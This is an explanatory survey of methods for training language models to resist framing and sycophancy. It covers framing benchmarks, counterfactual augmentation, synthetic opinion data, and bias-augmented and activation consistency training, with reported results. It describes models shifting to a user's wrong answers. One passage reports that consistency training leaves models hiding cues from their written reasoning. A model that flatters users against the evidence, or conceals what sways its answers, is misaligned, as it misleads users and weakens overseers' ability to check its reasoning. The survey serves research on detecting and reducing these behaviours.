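# Training Language Models to Resist Framing Without Locking In Their Mistakes

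## What framing does to a model's answers and what training could change

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, starting from a prompt, the text a user types in. Two prompts can ask for the same thing and still get different answers because one leans towards an answer or mentions what the user thinks. Researchers have tried to remove this effect by training models further on several versions of the same question, so that they answer every version alike. This work overlaps with research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards a user's view more than the evidence warrants.

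*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 decisions, such as choosing a name for a cat. The neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?" One slanted version was "Luna is the better choice, right?" Another stated the user's opinion first, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Both slanted versions reveal the same preference, and neither adds any information about the names. Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's own preference for one would cancel out. Stating the opinion raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and it raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models. The tag "right?" lowered agreement by about 7 points on average, with 35 models agreeing significantly less and 8 significantly more. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna (the shared name is a coincidence), agreement fell by 28 points with the tag and rose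 by 48 with the stated opinion.

These effect sizes depend on which wording counts as neutral. The tag lowered agreement by 17 points on average when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", but by 1.4 points when the neutral question listed both names.

Framing also sways models on questions with a single right answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models some 42,600 short factual questions. They asked each question in three versions: alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Every model scored highest with the correct opinion and lowest with the incorrect one. An incorrect opinion lowered accuracy most when the prompt presented it as shared between user and model ("We think the answer is X"). Accuracy then fell to 28%, 29 percentage points below the score on the question alone. Whether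 the user claimed to be an expert changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

Wording alone can also slant a prompt, even when the prompt states no opinion. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports how models chose between options A and B in two logically equivalent versions of the same choice. They picked B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other, with 1,640 responses to each.

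### Invariance and correctness

A model's *stance* is the answer or position it gives on a question of fact or value. *Framing* is anything in a prompt that presents a question differently without giving a reason to answer it differently. Tversky and Kahneman described the idea in psychology in 1981, and *DeFrame* (2026) is one of several papers that apply it to language models. A *clean prompt* contains the question without the added framing, and a *framed prompt* contains the same question with it. A user's opinion stated without reasons is a borderline case, because the user may know something and the opinion is therefore slight evidence. It acts as framing to the extent that it moves the answer further than that evidence could justify.

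*Invariance* means giving the same stance to both prompts. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write it as f(x) = f(T(x)) in *Same Question, Different Answers*, where x is a prompt, T is a change of wording that keeps the meaning, and f(x) is the model's answer. *Correctness* means that the stance matches the truth, so it doesn't apply to questions with no true answer, such as the one about the cat's name. *Calibration* means that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% are right.

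The equation for invariance doesn't measure correctness, so a model that answered "Sydney" to every question in every wording would satisfy it. The table shows each combination of invariance and correctness for the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with the answer to the clean prompt first and the answer to the framed prompt second.

| | Clean answer correct | Clean answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
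| **Same stance on both prompts** | Canberra, Canberra: invariant and correct | Sydney, Sydney: invariant and wrong |
| **Stance changes** | Canberra, Sydney: the framing displaced a correct answer | Sydney, Canberra: the framing displaced an error |

Training that rewards only agreement across framings gives both cells in the upper row the same score. It also cannot improve calibration, since a model may assign "Sydney" a probability of 95% under every framing.

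Some real models fall in the upper right-hand cell. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice tests, using the original wording of the questions and five paraphrases. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), those that answered more consistently tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.79). The six weakest models had almost identical scores on each test, all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A perfectly consistent model that chose the same option number every time would produce the same pattern.

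The lower row is easy to overlook because its two cells cancel out in an average. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions, after checking that each rewording asked for exactly the same information. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. On one set of factual questions, a small Qwen model's majority answer across wordings was right exactly as often as its answer to the original wording, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The two answers were graded differently on 23% of the questions.

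### FramingQA

A test of framing therefore has to compare a model's answers to different versions of the same question. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that does this in law, finance, medicine and robotics. It has 756 contexts, such as a person's account of a legal problem or a clinical case report, for which domain experts determined the right answer. The 54,756 questions based on these contexts vary in phrasing and slant while the facts stay the same.

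In one legal context, the user wants to bring a small-claims action against a national chain whose local store has closed, and asks whom to file it against. The correct category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting wrong one. Kim and colleagues introduce the slant at three nested levels. At the *root* level, only the question is slanted ("Is this a consumer question?"). At the *propositional* level, a premise accompanies the question as grounds for the answer, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the closed store. The *global* level combines the two, with the premise followed by the slanted question. Some versions name the correct category and others a wrong one. The yes/no questions also come in negated form ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), which reverses the right answer so that a model that always agrees gains no advantage.

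The nine open models range from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In the multiple-choice format, they got 55–62% of the neutral questions right. They scored 70–90% on versions that named the correct option and 48–62% on versions that named a wrong one. Only Mistral 24B and Phi-4 did slightly better when a wrong option was named than on the neutral question. Kim and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, which gives a model credit for a context only if it answers every version of the question correctly.

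| Model (multiple choice) | Average accuracy on single questions | Contexts with every version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 59.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.8% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4% | 1.4% |

Good accuracy on each version does not guarantee stable answers across versions. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B differ by just over one point in average accuracy, but Phi-4 stays correct across all versions in more than twice as many contexts.

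In the yes/no format, average scores were between 52% and 61%, and no model answered every version of even one context correctly. Each yes/no context has about 60 versions, and guessing would score 50%, so models this close to chance were very unlikely to get a whole context right. Difficulty with negation may explain much of their low accuracy. The multiple-choice results are therefore better evidence of the effect of framing. Errors in that format also clustered far more than independent mistakes would, so a model can be consistent on some contexts and highly sensitive to framing on others.

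The slanted question seems to lower scores more than the slanted premise. With slants towards a wrong option, Mistral 7B scored 27.5% at the root level, 35.2% at the global level and 85.2% at the propositional level. The last figure may be unreliable, because it is well above any model's score on the neutral question, and a misleading premise should not help. The published templates for that level name the correct option in the question while the premise points to a wrong one, which may have revealed the answer.

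Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini plan household tasks in a robotics simulator. On average, it completed 56% of the work with the plain instruction, 55% when the stated purpose fitted the task, and 52% when it did not. It succeeded on every version in only 3.7% of episodes.

All the text models in the study had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and none is among today's strongest. Within each model family, larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that a user's assertion still leads newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude 5, to adopt wrong answers they would otherwise reject.

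### The training tools

Training against framing usually starts from a finished model and adjusts its parameters. The simplest tool is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers supply prompts together with the answers they want. As Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, sets out, the model assigns a probability π to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and training lowers the loss

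L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the t-th token of the wanted text and sₜ is everything before it. The loss falls as the wanted tokens become more probable. To counter framing, a developer can pair the slanted cat question with the answer that the neutral question should receive.

Preference training works from comparisons. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used version, DPO, which learns from such pairs without a separate model to score the answers. Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the loss for one pair comes to

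L = −log σ(β[Δ(model in training) − Δ(reference model)]).

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β scales the comparison. Training thus widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers relative to its starting value. The rejected answer might follow the user's slant.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward, a number that scores each answer, and needs no example answer to copy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and computes an advantage for each: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two answers more probable and the other two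 less probable, and limits how much changing the probabilities can improve the training objective in each update. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for changing the model, even when all four answers are wrong.

Several methods also need a measure of how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

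D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which sums over the possible answers x and equals zero only when P and Q are identical. Suppose that a model says yes with probability 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the framed one. With natural logarithms the divergence from the first distribution to the second is about 0.19; in the opposite direction it is about 0.22, so KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense. Developers use it to keep a model close to its starting point during training, and they can also use it to penalise a gap between clean and framed answers. It is blind to truth: two prompts that both give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 have a divergence of zero.

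### Three families of method, and what can go wrong

*Paired counterfactual augmentation* expands the training data with pairs of prompts that differ in only one chosen feature and have the same target answer. *Consistency regularization* penalizes disagreement between the model's outputs, or its internal states, on related prompts. A similar method, bias-augmented consistency training, fine-tunes the model to give a slanted prompt the same answer it gave the clean one. *Invariant risk minimization* divides the data into sets, called environments, that differ in how strongly a misleading cue is associated with the right answer. For example, the user's opinion might be right nine times in ten in one environment and twice in ten in another. A model that relies on the opinion will do well in the first and badly in the second, so the method favours ways of answering that work in both.

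Each family of training methods can make a model's answers agree across framings but cause other problems. If the target answer is wrong, training can make the error more frequent or more stable across framings, which is called entrenchment. A model that learns to ignore what a prompt adds may also ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that models that yield less to users also tend to yield less to reliable sources. A model can also give consistent answers by hedging, refusing or listing both sides when it should give a substantive answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models already shift from partial agreement to no stance when they reply to a user.

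## Building pairs of prompts that differ only in framing

Training a model to resist framing starts with deciding which differences between prompts it should ignore. Training on two prompts with the same target answer teaches the model to ignore the difference between them. If that difference is a reason to answer differently, the training makes the model worse.

### Which differences should a model ignore?

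Suppose that a user asks, "My basil is wilting. Does it need more water?" The table shows six ways to change this prompt.

| Type of difference | Example | Should the stance stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Is my wilting basil short of water?" | Yes |
| Presupposition | "My basil is wilting. How much more water does it need?" | Yes, if the prompt presupposes the point in question |
| Stated opinion | "My basil is wilting. I think it needs more water. Does it?" | Usually, or nearly |
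| User identity | "I'm a retired teacher. My basil is wilting. Does it need more water?" | Yes here, but not when identity affects the right answer |
| Argument | "Dry basil wilts, so my wilting basil must be dry. Does it need more water?" | Only if the argument is bad or adds nothing |
| Evidence | "My basil is wilting and its soil is soaking wet. Does it need more water?" | No |

A model should answer differently worded prompts the same way as long as they mean the same thing. Reordering the options in a prompt, for example, clearly doesn't change its meaning. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which of two texts was better. The model changed its answer 51% of the time when they swapped the order of the texts.

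A presupposition is something the user takes for granted. A user who asks "How much more water does it need?" assumes that the plant needs more water and wants to know the amount, so the reply has to differ from the reply to the clean prompt. The model should still take the same stance by pointing out that the plant may not need water at all. But some presuppositions are facts that the user is in a position to know. "Why did my basil wilt after I moved it outside?" presupposes that the plant was indoors before, and a good answer uses that information.

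How much weight a stated opinion deserves depends on what the user is likely to know. Identity is irrelevant to the basil question, but a person's age and sex affect which medical screening they need. A model may also explain the same answer more simply to a child. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender by whether the difference should affect the response. They acknowledge that deciding whether identity matters can be a value judgement.

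Arguments are harder, because the model has to judge them on their merits. The argument in the table is invalid, since basil also wilts when it has too much water. A model trained to ignore every argument would resist this one but would also ignore sound ones. Arguments can have large effects. When Chua and colleagues inserted reasoning for a wrong option, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that option 67 percentage points more often, even though they stated in the prompt that the user didn't know whether the reasoning was correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model chose it 23 points more often.

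Training should not require a model to give the same answer when one prompt in a pair adds relevant evidence. Wet soil, for example, is a good reason to stop watering. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model should resist unsupported pressure but still revise its answer on genuine evidence. Some statements, however, only look like evidence. One prompt that Chua and colleagues used mentions that option B starts with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet. Irrelevant facts like this made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the option they mentioned 14 percentage points more often.

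### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of ignoring a feature. Let X be a text and Z a feature that should not affect the prediction, such as the user's opinion. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had been different. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when changing Z alone leaves its prediction the same:

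f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps on texts with a total probability of zero. A clean prompt and a framed prompt are an example of X(z) and X(z′).

The definition covers everything in the text that Z influences. For example, Veitch and colleagues consider predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive, with the reviewer's sentiment as Z. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment cannot use this extra detail, even though it helps predict the votes. Invariance can therefore reduce accuracy when Z affects parts of the text that are relevant to the right answer.

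Most datasets don't contain such pairs. A dataset of reviews, for example, doesn't include the review that the same person would have written in a worse mood. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which statistical pattern an invariant predictor would produce in ordinary data. Developers can then add a *regularizer*, a term in the training loss that penalizes departures from that pattern. The right pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

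In film reviews, for example, the label causes the text, because reviewers choose words that explain their star rating. Let Z be the film's genre, and suppose that 80% of the comedies in the data have good ratings but only 40% of the horror films do. A perfect predictor that ignored genre would still predict good ratings at those rates. Its predictions f(X) would differ between genres overall, but they would be independent of genre among films with the same true label Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Penalizing the overall difference between genres would push this predictor into making mistakes.

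With helpful votes, the text causes the label, because people read a review before they vote. Suppose that book buyers write happier reviews than other customers and also vote "helpful" more readily. Sentiment and votes are then correlated because both depend on the type of product. Now suppose a predictor uses only how clearly a review is written, and clarity is unrelated to sentiment and to the type of product. Its predictions will have the same distribution for happy and unhappy reviews, so f(X) ⊥ Z. But the distributions will differ among reviews with the same number of votes. An unhappy review with many votes is less likely to have been read by book buyers, so it is more likely to have earned its votes by being clear. A penalty on differences within each vote level would therefore raise this predictor's loss, even though it uses only clarity.

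Veitch and colleagues turn these patterns into two penalties, here for a feature and a label that each take the values 0 and 1:

marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1))

conditional penalty = Σ_y MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=y)).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Training minimizes the usual prediction loss plus λ times one of the penalties, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The conditional penalty suits data in which the label causes the text. When the text causes the label, the choice depends on what links Z to the label. The marginal penalty suits a link that comes from a common cause, while the conditional penalty is right if the link is purely spurious and comes only from how someone selected the data.

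Experiments with BERT, an early language model often used to classify text, support the distinction. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues planted a meaningless cue in product reviews by changing common words, for example "the" to "thexxxxx". The star rating was the label, so the label caused the text. They then switched the cue in each review and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The conditional penalty reduced such changes to 1.4%, while the marginal penalty got them no lower than 2.8%, and strong versions of it reduced accuracy. On real reviews in which the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

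These penalties are a substitute for pairs. An invariant predictor must show the right pattern across a distribution of texts, but a predictor that shows the pattern can still fail to be invariant on individual texts. Veitch and colleagues also say that it isn't obvious how to extend their method to tasks such as question answering. Developers who train against framing can usually write both versions of a prompt and compare the answers directly. They can also assign the user's opinion at random, so that it isn't associated with the right answer. An invariant model then satisfies both patterns, and the choice between penalties no longer matters.

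### Pairs with known labels

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced an influential version of paired counterfactual augmentation in which every example has a known label. Their pairs are the opposite of framing pairs, because the edit changes the right answer and leaves the irrelevant features alone. They paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, and told them to make the new label fit, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

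The edits work because any text left unchanged appears once with each label. In the original reviews, "romantic" tended to appear with positive labels and "horror" with negative ones. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so the words no longer predicted the label in the combined data.

The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network, a bidirectional LSTM, after training on different sets of reviews.

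| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,700 edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both sets (3,400) | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 80.4% | 59.6% |

The last row shows that the gain on edited reviews did not come from more data. BERT was less dependent on the edits, scoring 82.2% on edited reviews after training on 1,700 originals and 95.1% after training on both originals and edits.

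Later work found narrower benefits. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the method on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The edited examples helped no more than the same amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust to difficult examples.

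Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza and the second is "The two children near the lady are eating something." A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", so the second sentence now contradicts the first. Because "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels, a model trained on this pair may treat the number as irrelevant and miss the contradiction when a sentence mentions three children.

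Joshi and He proved a version of this for a simple linear model. An informative feature that nobody edits looks just like a misleading one, so the model learns to ignore it. Under their assumptions, partial editing gives a larger error than no editing when

‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767,

where ‖μ₁‖² is the share of the informative signal that the edited features carry. Editing less than about three-quarters of the signal can therefore be worse than editing nothing.

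Joshi and He found the same problem in experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Models trained only on edits that inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on test examples of that kind, compared with 74.9% for models trained on ordinary data. On examples in which the edit added or removed a negation, the models trained on insertions reached 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for those trained on ordinary data. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and mixed in more types of edit, models did better on sentences from other sources.

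Edits can also strengthen a shortcut that is already in the data. Workers often created a contradiction by adding "not", so negation words became even more closely associated with contradictions. Joshi and He tested models on sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on one such test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another. Shared words were also more strongly associated with the label "follows from" in the edited data. On a test of that shortcut, models scored below 10% whether they were trained on ordinary or edited data.

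These models are much weaker than current ones, but the problem is in the data, so it can also arise with framing pairs. If every framed prompt in the training set begins with "I think the answer is", a model can learn to ignore that phrase and still be swayed by "We both know that".

### Random opinions on true and false claims

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, applied known labels to users' opinions by turning examples from 17 public datasets into claims that were either true or false. For example, if a dataset labels the text "this movie is great" as positive, the true claim is that this text "is positive sentiment" and the false claim is that it "is not positive sentiment".

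Wei and colleagues used a fixed template that introduced the user as a professor of linguistics and gave the user's view of a claim. They chose at random whether the claim was true and, separately, whether the user agreed with it. They also varied the user's name, age and universities, and the order of the two answer options. The target answer was "Agree" for every true claim and "Disagree" for every false one. The user's opinion therefore gave no information about the target.

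They then removed claims that the model did not already know to be true or false. They deleted the user's opinion from each of 100,000 prompts and kept the original prompt for training only if the model answered the version without the opinion correctly. They did this because a model can learn that truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion only if it can tell what is true. With a claim such as "foo + bar = baz", the model can't detect why the target answer agrees with the user in some examples and not in others. Training on such claims may teach it to answer at random after seeing an opinion.

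Wei and colleagues trained four versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google model, with 8 to 540 billion parameters. They mixed five parts of the new data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes for the smallest model. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the models then matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. This is some evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of question, because every claim in the new data had a correct answer.

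The results were stronger on plainly wrong sums, such as "1 + 1 = 956446". Before training, all but the smallest model rejected these sums almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user gave one. After training, the three larger models rejected them almost every time in both cases, while the smallest model began to accept all of them. The smallest model's accuracy on the original training claims had been close to chance, so many claims probably passed the filter because of lucky guesses. The filter also mattered for larger models, since one of the models with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically on the sums without it.

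Wei and colleagues point out an important gap in this test. All the sums were wrong, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. They didn't test correct sums because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize them even without an opinion in the prompt.

### When the user in the data is always wrong

The prompts must include both true claims and correct users, as a small example shows. One claim is that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, which is true, and the other is that Venus is, which is false. In each prompt, the user agrees or disagrees with one of these claims and then asks whether the model agrees.

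| Claim | User's opinion | Target answer | Answer that copies the user | Answer that opposes the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury is closest | Agrees | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Mercury is closest | Disagrees | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Venus is closest | Agrees | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Venus is closest | Disagrees | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

The two Mercury prompts form a counterfactual pair, as do the two Venus prompts, because the prompts in each pair differ only in the user's opinion and have the same target. A Mercury prompt and a Venus prompt with the same user opinion form a pair like those of Kaushik and colleagues, in which the claim and the target both change. A model that always copies the user, always opposes the user, or always agrees with the claim gives the target answer on two of the four prompts. To give it on all four, the model must judge the claim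 itself.

Suppose the developers want to train the model to resist mistaken users, and keep only the prompts in which the user is wrong (the Mercury prompt with a user who disagrees and the Venus prompt with a user who agrees). Opposing the user then always gives the target answer, so a model that does this can get as low a training loss as one that judges the claim. Adding the two prompts in which the user is right solves this, because opposing the user gives the wrong answer there. Clean prompts alone wouldn't be enough, since a model can answer those from knowledge and still oppose every opinion it sees.

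The user's suggestion should be right as often as a random guess, so that it carries no information about the answer. That means half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. If the suggestion is never right on four-option questions, a model that would otherwise guess can rule out the suggested option and raise its accuracy from 25% to 33%. If the suggestion is right half the time, the model can reach 50% by copying it. Chua and colleagues avoided both problems by having the user suggest a random option, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be "uncorrelated from the bias, not anti-correlated".

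Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts in which the user prefers an incorrect answer, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They then measured how often the models resisted wrong suggestions and how accurately they answered questions with no suggestion. Neither measure would reveal a model that had learned to reject correct suggestions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a balanced dataset for direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each trivia question appears once with a user who proposes a wrong answer and once with a user who proposes the right one. Both users ask, "Am I correct?", and the preferred reply corrects the mistaken user and agrees with the other. For models that process sound, *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports a training mix with 3,750 examples of misleading users and 1,250 of correct ones.

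Tests also need cases where the user is right. *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024), a study of models that take images as well as text, has the user propose a wrong answer when the model's first answer is right, and the right answer when it is wrong. A model that has become stubborn will do well in the first case and badly in the second.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar test on 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. The user gave the correct answer and added, "I am not sure". Three models fine-tuned on data against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Without that training, and with an instruction to reason step by step, the models accepted 61% to 75%. The result shows that training against sycophancy can make models reject good corrections. The models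 may have learned either to oppose users or to ignore them, since a model that ignored users would also have kept most of its wrong answers. Ignoring them is more likely, because the training data came from the method of Wei and colleagues, in which users are right as often as they are wrong. Such balanced data removes the incentive to oppose users, but it still teaches the model that a user's opinion is no evidence of the correct answer.

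## Training a model to repeat the answer it gives without the framing

Wei and colleagues could give every training claim a target answer because public datasets already contained the right labels. Most questions people ask have no such label. Consistency training instead uses the answer the model gives without the framing as the target. If a model answers "Canberra" when simply asked for Australia's capital, developers can train it to give the same answer when the user suggests Sydney.

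Researchers had earlier used this kind of training on classifiers, which sort texts or images into categories. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, worked with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They made an altered copy of each unlabelled example and trained the classifier to make the same prediction for both versions. For text they used back-translation, which means translating a passage into another language and back (*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2020). The copies read like real text and keep the original meaning, so it is fairly safe to require the same prediction.

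In that work, the labelled examples tied the classifier's predictions to the truth. Most later methods for language models don't use labels, so their training signal doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, calls sycophancy a failure of invariance and describes several of these methods as optimizing invariance directly.

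### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which has four steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt and save its response, including any written reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B. This makes the framed prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it receives the framed prompt.
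4. Mix in ordinary instructions, again with the model's own responses, so that it keeps following instructions well.

The loss for one pair of prompts is

L = −log π_θ(y | framed prompt),

where π_θ is the model in training and y is the response that the original model gave to the clean prompt. This is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, except that the wanted text comes from the model's response to a different prompt. Averaged over many sampled responses, the loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the original model's clean responses to the trained model's framed ones. It is therefore lowest when the model responds to the framed prompt exactly as it used to respond to the clean one.

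Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 framed prompts in which the user suggested an answer. They used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varied its place in the prompt. They tested the model on new questions with this framing and with eight others it had not seen in training. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on clean prompts and its own responses to them, to measure how much of the change came from fine-tuning alone.

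The figures below are in percentage points. For most cues, they measure how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the texts, they measure how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
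| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square that marked the right option in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Earlier examples that reward judging a bet by its outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two texts | 51 | 48 | 49 |
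| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the other eight cues fell by 37%, or 16 points. The control accounts for 5 of those points, so training on framed prompts contributed about 11.

BCT worked least well on arguments and on the order of the texts. Chua and colleagues suggest that a bad argument leads the model to copy its flawed steps, while most other cues anchor the model to an option. The order of two texts adds no wording that the model could learn to ignore. The prompt also has no clean version, because the texts must appear in some order, so BCT cannot train against order directly.

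Training the model to resist suggestions didn't make its answers more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues asked 600 questions in ten wordings each and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. Varying the wording of the suggestion during training did make the model more resistant to cues it wasn't trained on. The average effect of those cues fell by 37%, compared with 20% when training used only one wording.

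Accuracy on clean questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control scored 61.1%, so the drop probably comes from fine-tuning in general. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. A model does worse on these tasks if it disregards what the user wrote.

As a side effect, BCT also trains the model not to mention cues in its written reasoning, because the clean-prompt responses it learns from have no cue to mention. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested two models in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. When a cue still switched a model's answer after BCT, the response mentioned the cue much less often than before training. This makes the remaining cue-driven errors harder to spot by reading the model's reasoning.

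### Activation consistency training

BCT constrains only the text a model produces. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also tried to make the model's internal processing the same for both prompts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The values in this list after a given layer are the model's activations at that point.

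The researchers first tested the idea without training, using activation patching. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the prompt without the framing and saved the model's activations. Then they ran it on the framed prompt and replaced its activations with the saved ones. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and the user in the framed prompt suggested a wrong answer. With patching at every layer, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the suggestion's influence doesn't pass through one layer alone.

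Patching requires a clean version of every prompt, which developers don't have when real users write the prompts. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead changes the model's parameters so that it produces similar activations by itself. The loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(framed) − sg(h_init,t,l(clean))‖²,

where h_θ,t,l is the list of activations at token t and layer l in the model being trained, and h_init,t,l is the same list in the original model. The double bars give the length of the difference between the two lists. The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat the clean activations as constants. Training can then lower the loss only by moving the framed activations towards the clean ones. If the clean activations could move too, the model could also lower the loss by processing clean prompts as if they contained the suggestion.

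The average covers only the *shared suffix*, the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5" and the framed prompt puts "A math expert usually answers (B)" in front of it. The shared suffix is then the whole clean prompt. In the framed version, the model processes the remark about the expert before it reaches these tokens, so its activations on them can differ from the clean ones. Training on the loss reduces this difference.

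Irpan and colleagues adopted this restriction because training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge. But when the cue is at the end of the prompt, the restriction leaves almost nothing to train on, because the shared suffix contains little more than the fixed tokens that close every prompt.

### How BCT and ACT compare with other training

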